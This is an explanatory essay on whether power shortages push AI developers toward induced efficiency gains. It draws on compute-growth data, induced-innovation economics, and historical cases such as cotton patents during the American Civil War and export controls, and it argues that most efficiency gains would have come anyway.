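# Whether Power Shortages Make AI More Efficient, and How Much of the Slowdown That Offsets

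## Power, computing and efficiency in AI

Data centers train and run AI models, and the largest draw as much electricity as a city. Some people expect that if AI developers cannot get enough power, they will build more efficient chips, cooling and algorithms. AI capability would then keep rising, and its growth would slow less than it would without those efficiency gains. Their usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of low-cost models.

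In *Powering Data*, a Columbia Business School briefing, Prasad, Kim and Wagner (2026) also point to efficiency gains from chips, cooling and model design. They think these gains can help data center operators cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 40, but doubt that this will fully offset growth in demand. They are discussing total consumption, while the claim about shortages concerns how much capability developers can get under a power limit. A power limit is a ceiling, set by the grid, a permit or a law, on the electricity that AI data centers can draw.

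### From electricity to effective compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations available to train, run or experiment on AI models. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single multiplication or addition. Training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a July 2026 guide from the research group Epoch AI.

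Two developers with the same compute can end up with very different models, because better algorithms and better training data get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency expresses how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, counting gains from data as well as from algorithms. Physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is effective compute, and Epoch AI explains it in a February 2026 newsletter as the compute that the older methods would have needed to do equally well. Starting from the power supply, the product has six factors:

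effective compute = power drawn × (1 / PUE) × operations per joule × utilization × running time × algorithmic efficiency

A watt is one joule per second, so the terms before algorithmic efficiency multiply to give a number of operations. For example, a data center might draw 100 megawatts (MW).

Not all of a data center's electricity reaches its computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity a data center uses divided by the amount that reaches its computing equipment, so its minimum is 1.0. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.4 for an AI data center at peak load, which means that about 71 MW of every 100 MW reaches the computing equipment. The rest goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. PUE varies between sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, while the Uptime Institute, which studies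 data centers, puts the global average for all kinds of data centers at around 1.6.

Operations per joule is the same quantity as operations per second per watt, or performance per watt. (For a model that serves users, engineers may count tokens, the word fragments it produces, instead of operations.) Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs up to 1.4 trillion operations per joule, by the figures in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). That figure excludes the power used by ordinary processors, networking and storage. By Epoch AI's ratios, only about 41 of the 71 MW reaches the AI chips. The equipment as a whole therefore performs about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, and the site peaks at roughly 5.7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. These estimates are rough because the ratios come from a newer generation of Nvidia servers.

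No site sustains its peak arithmetic rate. Utilization, the fraction of that peak that goes into useful work, is 30 to 40% in typical clusters with several clients, according to *From Chips to Grids*, a study from the European think tank interface. According to the study, cooling, networking and power conversion also keep using electricity while chips are idle. At 40% utilization, the example site does 2.3 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, or about 2 × 10²⁶ over 100 days, which is the scale of a recent frontier training run.

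If a new training method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, the run becomes equivalent to 6 × 10²⁶ operations with the old method, with no change to the building or its power bill. Some savings can be much larger. Epoch AI's newsletter cites DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, although this approach required training BERT first.

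### What a power limit fixes

A power limit directly constrains only one factor in the product, the power drawn. Developers can still improve the other five, but some have much more room for improvement than others. Cutting PUE from 1.4 to a perfect 1.0 would multiply computing by 1.4, and raising utilization from 40% to an unattainable 100% would multiply it by 2.5, but each gain is available only once. Training runs can last longer, because a limit on power does not limit total energy, but many already exceed 100 days, and developers in a fast-moving field want results sooner. Only performance per watt and algorithmic efficiency can keep compounding year after year, and most of the argument is about them.

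The effect of a power shortage also depends on where the limit applies. If it covers a site's total power draw, the operator can use power saved on cooling to run more chips, which is not possible if it covers only the computing equipment. If only one site or region is short of power, a developer can spread a training run over several, as Google DeepMind has already done across data center campuses. Even under an industry-wide limit, each developer has some choice over how to divide its own supply. According to Epoch AI, AI power demand is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users), so a company could keep its training runs growing for a while by serving fewer users.

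The factors are also not fully independent. Researchers find better algorithms partly by trial, which requires electricity for experimental compute, meaning compute used for research rather than for the final training run or for serving users. Some improvements are scale-dependent gains, which save a larger factor of compute the more compute a developer uses. For example, a method might halve the compute needed for a small run and cut it by 90% for a huge one. A limit that keeps runs small would then reduce the benefit of algorithms that developers already have.

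### How fast the factors grow

The first four rows below give growth rates from an analysis of frontier training by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electric power research institute. The last row gives the figure that researchers most often quote for algorithmic progress.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 4–5× |
| Power drawn by the largest training runs | 2.2× to date; 2.2–2.9× forecast |
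| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 1.4× |
| Length of training runs | 1.26–1.5× to date; 1.1–1.2× forecast |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3×, very uncertain |

The physical rows are consistent with each other. Growth in compute, divided by growth in chip efficiency and in run length, should equal growth in power, and 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4) is about 2.3. Newer data show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows training compute growing 5× a year since 2020. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, or 2.3× a year, according to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The ratio between these rates is 1.4, the same as the yearly growth in chip efficiency used above.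 The gap is similar for whole companies. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts (GW) each by the end of 2026, a rise of 2.5 to 3 times, from which Epoch AI infers about four times the compute.

The chip figure may be slightly too high. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives 40% a year, but its doubling time of 2.7 years implies only 29%. It also reports that Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of about 32% a year. A range of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year is safer.

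The rate of algorithmic progress is much more uncertain. The 3× figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who used data from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 16× to 60× for more recent models. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×.

These rates all describe training, but serving users has also become much more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026 while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the work done per unit of computing rose by a factor of about 1.8.

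### Background gains, induced gains and the offset

Every rate in the table comes from years when the power supply for AI was growing quickly. Chips still improved by a third or more a year because customers wanted more computing per chip, per dollar and per watt. Efficiency gains that would have happened without a power limit are background gains, and those that happen only because of the limit are induced gains. For example, if chip designers would have multiplied performance per watt by 1.4 next year without a power shortage, and a shortage pushes them to multiply it by 1.6, the induced gain is 1.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.14. Economists use the term induced innovation for invention that shifts toward saving an input because it has become scarce or expensive.

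The distinction between background and induced gains matters because the claim has two parts. The first is that capability keeps rising under a power limit, which background gains alone could make true. If power were frozen while chips improved 1.4× a year and algorithms 3×, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year, provided the freeze did not disturb either trend. The second part is that AI slows less than the missing power suggests. Background gains cannot support this, because without the limit developers would have had the same improved chips and algorithms, and more electricity to run them. Only induced gains can narrow the gap between progress with the limit and progress without it.

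The offset is the share of the slowdown that induced gains make up. Because the factors multiply, doublings are a convenient way to count it. Suppose effective compute would have grown 16-fold over some period without a limit, and grows only 4-fold under one if background gains are all there is. The limit has cost two doublings. If the shortage also calls forth new savings worth a factor of two, growth comes to 8-fold, developers have recovered one doubling of the two, and the offset is 50%. In general,

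offset = log(induced gain) ÷ log(growth without the limit ÷ growth with the limit and background gains only)

An offset of 100% would mean that the shortage does not reduce capability at all. It might also delay some background gains, for instance by leaving researchers less compute for experiments, and the slowdown would then be larger than the lost power alone would cause.

### How scarce power is in late 2026

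Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. The estimate multiplies chip sales by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. This is capacity, and actual consumption is lower because the chips do not all run at full power at once. The largest site in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 1,037 MW of computing equipment, compared with San Diego's average draw of about 800 MW.

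Data centers' demand for electricity is growing much faster than grids usually do. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that data center consumption rose 17% that year, while electricity demand worldwide rose 3%. For data centers that focus on AI, the rise was 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Gas turbines and transformers have become harder to get, and the number of proposed projects is straining the planning systems that approve grid connections. The IEA has also noted that some jurisdictions paused new data centers in earlier years while grid operators worked through a backlog of requests.

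Many developers, mostly in the United States, are trying to get around the grid connection queue by generating power on site with gas. This can be quick. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. But the IEA, using satellite tracking, found many of these projects still at an early stage, partly because an AI data center's demand swings too fast and too far for an on-site gas plant to follow easily.

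Governments have also begun to limit data centers. In July 2026 New York became the first US state to block new large data centers, for up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026; CBS News, *New York enacts nation's first statewide temporary ban on new data centers*). *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that the order covers projects that need more than 50 MW, and that more than 12 GW of large projects, including data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state at the time. Legislators in fourteen states have introduced bills to restrict data centers. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium before New York acted, but the governor vetoed it.

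Most restrictions in force are local, and voters added more in November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) relays CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states that would each restrict construction in some way. Data centers lost 40 of the 41 votes, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites concern over electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds anger over pollution.

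None of this caps the industry as a whole. If one town refuses a data center, the developer may build it in another, and New York's pause is temporary. Ostrovsky thinks US supply will "probably" keep up with demand, since electricity costs little compared with chips and anyone who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. The grid also has spare capacity outside peak hours. If data centers could give up 0.25% of their annual consumption by partly shutting down at peak times, the US grid could free 76 GW, though the technical obstacles are considerable. Ostrovsky's guide is dated July 14, 2026, the day New York announced its pause, so it doesn't account for the pause or the November votes.

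Memory has been scarce as well as power. Epoch AI judges that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. Power shortages have not visibly slowed chip sales so far. In October 2026, the computing capacity that manufacturers sell each quarter was still doubling every nine months. However, sales are an imperfect guide, because they also count any chips that sit in warehouses for lack of a grid connection.

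## The view that scarcity produces efficiency

A power limit produces induced gains only if it gives someone a reason to do research or install equipment that they would otherwise have skipped. Most people who expect this got the idea from limits on chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best, although US export controls kept the most advanced AI chips out of China. Many commentators concluded that the controls had pushed the company to economize.

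Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that "Scarcity fosters innovation." On this view, American developers with plentiful computing feel less pressure to use it well, while DeepSeek's engineers looked for cheaper ways to train because they knew they could not fill many buildings with the best chips. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* makes the same case, invoking the saying that necessity is the mother of invention. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (August 2025) adds that Chinese firms also responded to export controls by stockpiling chips and finding workarounds through cloud services. It cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that controls had hindered innovation among the affected firms.

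Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) are more careful in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*. Sheehan thinks DeepSeek's efficiency was probably a side effect of the controls. Winter-Levy points out that the company bought most of its chips while the sales were still legal, and that its chief executive named access to computing as its main obstacle.

For electricity, the clearest statement of this view is a trade article, Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Innovation Will Bridge The Gap For USA Data Center Power*. It predicts that the shortage of power for US data centers will spur more efficient chips, which could "probably close the gap", and will make large operators replace old chips early. It cites a Morgan Stanley projection that US data centers will be 45 GW short of power through 2028, and describes two data centers in Santa Clara, California, that stand empty until a grid upgrade due that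 year.

Some proposals would create the scarcity on purpose. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) presents a cap with tradable allowances as a way to encourage efficiency. Supporters of a moratorium on data centers could use the same reasoning to argue that little progress would be lost because research would shift toward efficiency, while opponents could use it to argue that a pause would fail to slow AI.

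### What a watt is worth under a binding limit

A power limit is binding when an operator would use more power if it could get it. Before the limit binds, a saved kilowatt-hour is worth its price on the bill, because the operator can buy another at that price. Once the limit binds, the operator can't buy more, so a saved kilowatt-hour is worth the profit from whatever computing it makes possible, which economists call its shadow price.

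A hypothetical 100 MW site that runs at full power all year and pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour has an annual electricity bill of about $70 million. Each year it sells $1 billion of computing and spends another $600 million on chips, buildings and everything else that grows with the amount of computing. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.

Suppose engineers find better cooling and power conversion that let the same chips do the same work with 10% less electricity. Without a limit on power, this saves $7 million a year. Under a binding limit on the whole site, the operator can use the freed 10 MW to run about 11% more servers. Revenue rises by $111 million, other costs rise by $67 million, and the electricity bill doesn't change, so the operator gains $44 million. That is about 51 cents per kilowatt-hour saved, more than six times the price of electricity. A research program that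 costs $20 million a year to find these improvements would therefore pay for itself only under the limit, where the gain is more than twice its cost.

A better algorithm that does the same work with 10% fewer operations has a different result, because it saves chips as well as electricity. Without a limit, the operator can do the same work with 10% less of everything and save $67 million. Under the limit, the existing chips do 11% more work, which brings in $111 million at no extra cost.

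| Improvement at the 100 MW site | Yearly value, no limit | Yearly value, binding limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less electricity for the same chips and work | $7 million | $44 million |
| 10% fewer operations for the same work | $67 million | $111 million |

So the limit multiplies the reward for saving electricity alone by about six, and the reward for better algorithms by less than two. Algorithms were already well worth improving because they also save chips, which cost far more than power. On these numbers, the scarcity view is strongest for cooling, power conversion and the energy efficiency of chips, and weaker for training methods like those that made DeepSeek famous.

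Operators do little of this research themselves, but suppliers also benefit from it, since a buyer with a fixed power supply will pay more for a chip that does more work per watt. Such a buyer may also scrap working chips years ahead of schedule. Old chips are cheap to keep running when power is plentiful, but when it is limited they use power that newer chips could do more work with.

The example holds the price of computing constant, which is reasonable for one site. But a limit on the whole industry would make computing scarcer and more expensive, which would raise every figure in the right-hand column. However, the high value lasts only as long as people expect the limit to bind. A chip designer who expects the grid to catch up in two years has little reason to start a project that takes four.

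### When scarcity steers invention toward saving

The economist John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs spurs invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) quotes this passage alongside the historian H. J. Habakkuk's claim that technology advanced faster in the United States than in Britain in the 19th century because scarce, expensive American workers gave manufacturers more reason to install machines.

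This sounds almost self-evident, but scarcity also works in the opposite direction. If there are fewer workers, fewer people can use a new machine, and firms that pay high wages have less profit to invest. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, calls the two forces the price effect, which draws invention toward scarce inputs, and the market size effect, which draws it toward abundant ones. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, writes the value of a new machine design in Acemoglu's model as

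V = β × p^(1/α) × Z / r

where Z is the quantity of the input that the machine works with, p is the price of the finished good, r is the interest rate, and α and β are constants. A shortage lowers Z, which makes the design less valuable, and raises p, which makes it more valuable.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which effect is larger. It measures how readily producers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. In the model, the relative level of technology for the two inputs is, in the long run, proportional to their relative quantity raised to the power σ − 1. If the supply of one input halves and σ is 0.5, so that the other input is a poor replacement, technology for the scarce input ends up 41% better relative to technology for the other. If σ is 2, its relative level halves, because producers switch to the substitute and inventors work on improving that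 instead.

For AI, the answer depends on which two inputs are involved. Electricity and chips are poor substitutes for each other because chips can't run without power. A shortage of electricity should therefore encourage inventions that get more out of each watt, as the scarcity view holds. But grid electricity and electricity from an on-site gas plant are nearly perfect substitutes. A shortage that affects only the grid should therefore draw a good deal of effort into turbines, fuel cells and batteries, work that doesn't improve performance per watt.

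All of this concerns the direction of invention. Acemoglu's 2010 paper gives a condition for when scarcity also increases the total amount of it. Output is Y(L, θ), where L is labor and θ is the level of technology. Labor scarcity encourages technological advance if better technology reduces the output that one more worker adds (∂²Y/∂L∂θ < 0), and discourages it if better technology increases that output. Acemoglu notes that in most standard models of economic growth better technology increases it, so scarcity slows progress. The exceptions are mostly models in which machines take over tasks that workers used to do.

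Applied to electricity instead of labor, the condition holds if a more efficient chip makes an extra megawatt less valuable. This happens if customers soon have all the computing they want. If they keep buying at close to the old price, an extra megawatt earns more with better chips than with worse ones, and a power limit reduces the total reward for improving chips.

The 100 MW site shows how this can happen. Suppose a limit holds AI data centers to 10 GW, or 100 such sites, when they would otherwise have grown to 30 GW, or 300 sites. A 10% saving in electricity alone would be worth $4.4 billion a year with the limit, compared with $2.1 billion without it. A 10% saving in computing operations would be worth $11.1 billion a year with the limit, compared with $20.1 billion without it. The price of computing would have to rise by about 80% to restore the reward for better algorithms. It might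 well rise that much with two thirds of the supply missing, but this isn't guaranteed.

Acemoglu also shows that induced gains can be real and still bring no net benefit. If competing firms have already chosen the best technology for their circumstances, a slightly scarcer input makes them change it, but their output, net of the technology's cost, is no higher than before. A small change from the best choice makes almost no difference to net output, because the gains take money and researchers that had other uses. The result fails where a few suppliers control the technology or where inventors' ideas spill over to others. AI has both features, with a handful of chip designers and a large published literature on algorithms, so the theory alone cannot settle whether induced technology would raise or lower net output.

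### Energy prices, appliances and patents

Economists have tested Hicks's idea mostly on energy. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, used decades of Sears catalogs and other public data to record the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters, the earliest from 1958. They then estimated how much it cost each year to build a model with a given capacity and energy use. This let them distinguish three kinds of change: all models getting cheaper to build, efficient models getting cheaper relative to inefficient ones, and manufacturers choosing to sell more of the efficient models that were already feasible.

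Higher energy prices had no detectable effect on the overall pace of innovation, but they did affect its direction for air conditioners. A 10% rise in the price of electricity was associated, three years later, with about a 10% fall in the extra cost of making a room air conditioner more efficient. There was no such effect for water heaters, which were also far more expensive to make efficient. In 1975, cutting energy use by 10% raised the cost of a water heater by about 40%, compared with 4% for a room air conditioner.

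To estimate the combined effect, Newell and colleagues simulated what would have happened if energy prices had stayed at their low 1973 level. Relative to the cost of making the appliances, actual prices had risen 24% for electricity and 69% for natural gas by 1993.

| Change in energy efficiency, 1973–1993 | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners (to 1988) | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
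| Total | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
| Due to energy prices | 8.2% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| Due to efficiency standards | 7.1% | not estimated | 7.6% |
| Due to neither | 12.7% | 36.8% | −1.1% |

Prices account for between 27% and 46% of the improvement. Part of that share comes from changes in what manufacturers chose to sell, which required no invention. The parts of the improvement do not add up exactly because the model is nonlinear, and the price estimate for room air conditioners is imprecise, with a standard error of 5 points.

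These shares differ from offsets because they compare the induced gain with all efficiency gains, while an offset compares it with the loss that the shortage caused. If a limit halved the power available to AI and induced a gain of 16%, the largest in the table, the offset would be log 1.16 ÷ log 2, or about 21%. Supporters of the scarcity view can fairly argue that AI would respond more strongly. A 24% rise in price is mild next to a sixfold rise in the value of a kilowatt-hour. Data center operators also watch their power use closely, whereas the makers of room air conditioners and water heaters responded clearly to energy prices only after the government required efficiency labels.

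It is hard to say how much scarcity increases efficiency, because the response may weaken as the easy savings run out. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices and a more useful stock of existing knowledge both led to more energy-saving invention. The data set covers more than 40,000 patents in 22 fields, from solar power to the reuse of industrial waste heat. In most fields, patent applications jumped during the energy crises of the 1970s. But Popp's 1998 draft shows that patenting in most fields peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. If each research dollar had kept producing as much as before, patenting should have stayed high until prices fell. Popp takes the early decline as a sign of diminishing returns to research.

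Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied industries in 18 wealthy countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, industries reliably produced more green inventions, but only 3.4% more.

### When inventors replace the scarce input

These studies look at periods when energy prices rose but energy remained available. The American Civil War, by contrast, cut off the supply of an input, raw cotton. In 1860 British cotton mills got 77% of their raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. After the Union navy blockaded Southern ports in 1861, American cotton became scarce, the mills' output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours.

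Hanlon (2015) collected British patents from 1855 to 1876 and sorted those for preparing and spinning cotton into 22 types. Indian cotton was dirtier than American cotton, its seeds were harder to remove, and existing machines tended to damage its fibers. Three types of machine dealt with these problems: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibers; and the parts of carding machines that remove dirt. Their share of the patents was 4 to 6% before the American Civil War, rose above 15% during it, and was back to 6% by 1867. Compared with the other 19 types, patents for these machines roughly tripled. One manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, had sold no gins before the war and went through four gin designs in four years.

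The cotton shortage during the American Civil War is an unusually clean example of induced innovation, because the war had nothing to do with British technology and the British government barely intervened in the market. However, inventors worked on ways to use Indian cotton, which replaced the scarce American cotton. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 15.5 to 17.9% by 1866–1868. Over the same period, waste of other cotton, mostly American, went from 9.6% to about 10%. Mills had a strong reason to save American cotton when it was scarcest, but there is no sign that they learned to use it more sparingly. The result fits Acemoglu's theory, because the two cottons were good substitutes. Published and new estimates put the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) between about 2 and more than 5, though none of them is precise.

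The gain was also small compared with the loss of output. With less waste, a pound of Indian cotton yielded roughly 5 to 8% more usable fiber. Better machines helped in other ways too, mainly by making it practical to spin Indian cotton in large quantities. But they did not prevent output from collapsing, and it rebounded only when the war ended.

The newest test in a field close to computing comes from trade restrictions. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses, including semiconductors. Officials had first listed 77 product categories, then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Relative to the second group, the first group cut its imports of the restricted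 products from the United States by 89.5%, raised research spending by 49.1% and filed 41.3% more patent applications. The response began quickly and grew over time.

Much of this effort again went into replacing the restricted goods. Chinese suppliers of those goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes a similar push since 2022, with Chinese firms and governments investing in domestic AI chips and the machines that make them. According to research that Liu and colleagues cite, China's 2010 cuts to its rare earth export quotas led to both kinds of response abroad, with new sources of supply and more innovation in the industries that depend on rare earths.

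Spending and patents measure effort. They do not show whether the sanctioned firms ended up with technology as good as they would have had without the controls, and the offset depends on that. Restrictions also do not always increase patenting. Some Chinese firms under US sanctions produced fewer and weaker patents, mainly because they lost their American research partners.

The cotton and export cases suggest that, for AI, the kind of power limit matters as much as its size. When grid connections are delayed, companies can still get power in other ways, such as from gas plants on site. A legal cap on all the power a data center uses, including power generated on site, would rule this out within the country. Companies would then have to improve efficiency or build abroad. The scarcity view is therefore more plausible for a comprehensive cap, which would also cause the greatest loss of power,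 than for the grid delays that prompted most of the discussion.

### Delay and crowding out

Critics of the scarcity view object that efficiency gains from scarcity arrive late. Newell and colleagues assumed a three-year lag between a change in energy prices and a new line of appliances, based on the time manufacturers needed to redesign and retool. Ley and colleagues found that the effect of energy prices on invention grows with the length of the lag. In a separate 1998 paper on 13 energy-intensive industries, Popp simulated a 10% tax on energy. Firms saved more in the short run by substituting other inputs than by inventing, but invention saved much more in the long run because each advance built on earlier ones.

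Inventors responded faster to the cotton shortage, and their speed depended on what they had to change. Patents for carding machines rose first, since many modified parts of machines that mills already owned. Dobson & Barlow took 53 orders during the war to alter at least 1,085 existing carding machines. Gins often required entirely new designs from British firms with little experience of making them, and gin patents did not peak until 1863 and 1864. Similarly, AI developers can change software and operating practices within months, while a new chip takes years to design and manufacture. During a power shortage of one or two years, most of the induced gains would have to come from software, where the power limit adds least to the existing incentive to improve efficiency.

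How quickly efficiency improves also depends on how long people expect a shortage to last. By 1862 some in Britain believed that the end of slavery would permanently reduce American cotton production, and Hanlon thinks this belief played an important part in decisions to invest in new machines. Few companies would redesign a chip because of a pause as short as New York's.

Critics also argue that redirected invention displaces other invention. If researchers who would have improved AI models work on saving electricity instead, part of the efficiency gain is offset by the lost improvements to models. The appliance study gives this some support, since higher energy prices changed the direction of innovation but not its overall pace. So do the results of Ley and colleagues, in which the same 10% rise in energy prices increased green inventions by 3.4% but the ratio of green to other inventions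 by 4.8%. This would mean that other inventions fell by about 1%, although the gap is small enough that it could be statistical noise.

The evidence from China suggests the opposite. The firms that lost access to American goods increased their patent applications in unrelated technologies by 41.6%, so they were doing more research of every kind. During the cotton shortage, British inventors also filed more patents overall for preparing and spinning cotton, and patents for the other types of spinning machine did not collapse. Both groups seem to have expanded their research under pressure, at least for a few years. It is less clear whether AI developers could do the same, because they already spend heavily on research and compete for a limited number of people.

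Crowding out also requires researchers who can move between fields. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) found that very few inventors hold patents in both clean and dirty energy technologies. They estimate that raising natural gas prices by the social cost of carbon (the estimated damage from emissions) would increase clean patenting by about a third over the medium term. If AI is similar, few algorithm researchers would become cooling engineers during a power shortage. Their work on models would continue, but the number of existing energy-efficiency specialists would limit how quickly the induced gains could grow.

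## The view that efficiency would have come anyway

A rival explanation for efficiency gains during a power shortage is that chip designers and AI developers would have made most of them anyway. Forecasters usually assume that chips and algorithms will keep improving at about their past rates, so anyone who adds the same improvements again as a response to scarcity counts them twice.

### Counting the same gain twice

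In two possible two-year futures, chips and algorithms improve equally fast, but power for AI keeps growing in one and stays flat in the other. The numbers are close to recent growth rates compounded over that period.

| Growth over two years | Power keeps growing | Power stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Power drawn | 5× | 1× |
| Performance per watt | 2× | 2× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 9× | 9× |
| Effective compute | 90× | 18× |

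All of the 18-fold growth in the right-hand column is background gain, not a result of the shortage. The shortage has set developers back by a factor of five, and they have recovered none of that, so the offset is zero.

The 18-fold forecast already includes a doubling in performance per watt, so adding that doubling again, on the grounds that companies will respond to the shortage by building better chips, counts it twice. The forecast then rises to 36-fold, and developers seem to have recovered 43% of the loss (log 2 ÷ log 5). Adding the algorithmic gain again too raises it to 324-fold, which would mean that AI grows faster with less power. A real induced gain requires chips or algorithms to improve more than they do in the left-hand column. If performance per watt rose 2.4-fold instead of 2-fold, effective compute would grow 21.6-fold and the offset would be 11%.

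Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, is easy to misread in this way. It forecasts what would happen if every planned US data center project not yet under construction were frozen, while projects under way finished and chips remained available. US data center capacity would level off around 2028 at 120 to 150 GW, or 2 to 2.5 times today's level, and yearly growth in effective compute would fall from 12–15× to about 6×.

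That sixfold growth already includes a yearly doubling in the energy efficiency of chips, multiplied by a tripling in algorithmic efficiency. Better chips would therefore make the slowdown milder only if their efficiency more than doubled each year, but Epoch AI's data support only 1.3–1.4× a year. Similarly, Semiconductor Engineering's prediction that more efficient chips could close the gap in US data center power holds only if the projected gap didn't already account for those chips.

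### Efficiency gains before the shortage

If these are background gains, efficiency should have risen quickly while power was still easy to get, and it did. The most detailed measurement comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity in May 2025, a 33-fold fall from roughly 8 watt-hours a year earlier. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of machines.

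They measured the electricity going into the servers that ran Gemini, then added the electricity used for cooling and other overhead. AI chips used 0.14 of the 0.24 watt-hours, and ordinary processors and memory used 0.06. Idle machines that Google keeps ready for surges in traffic used 0.02, and overhead used another 0.02. They left out training, data storage, users' own devices and the networks that carry prompts to Google.

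The 33-fold figure does not control for answer quality. To find the median, Elsworth and colleagues calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Google could therefore cut the median sharply by moving typical prompts to a smaller model, even if hard prompts still used as much electricity as before. The paper lists small models trained to imitate larger ones among the likely sources of the savings.

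Still, the result supports the background view, because each prompt also took much less machine time. This is the main reason emissions per prompt from sources such as hardware manufacturing fell 36-fold. Google would have wanted to free up those machines even if it had plenty of electricity. Its data centers also deliver more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier, a gain of about 43% a year that began well before the current shortage.

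Power was already limited in 2024, when the chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would take some work. That was a problem for companies planning giant new sites, but it is not an obvious reason for Google to make Gemini answer more efficiently.

Prices give a longer record. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill at different times over the past three years. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that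 score for 0.04 cents a question.

Coarser data suggest that prices have been falling at this rate since November 2021, so there is no sign that they began to fall faster as power became scarce. But prices measure efficiency only indirectly, since they also depend on profit margins and on how much investors will subsidize users. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls 75× a year at first and 4.7× a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

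Other estimates of the price decline vary widely. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found falls of 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level of performance, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives 5× to 10× from hardware, algorithms and economic forces combined. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusts posted prices for model quality and finds that they only about halve each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, increased token use faster than the price per token fell. Leaving out benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data changes Zhu's estimated yearly rate by two thirds.

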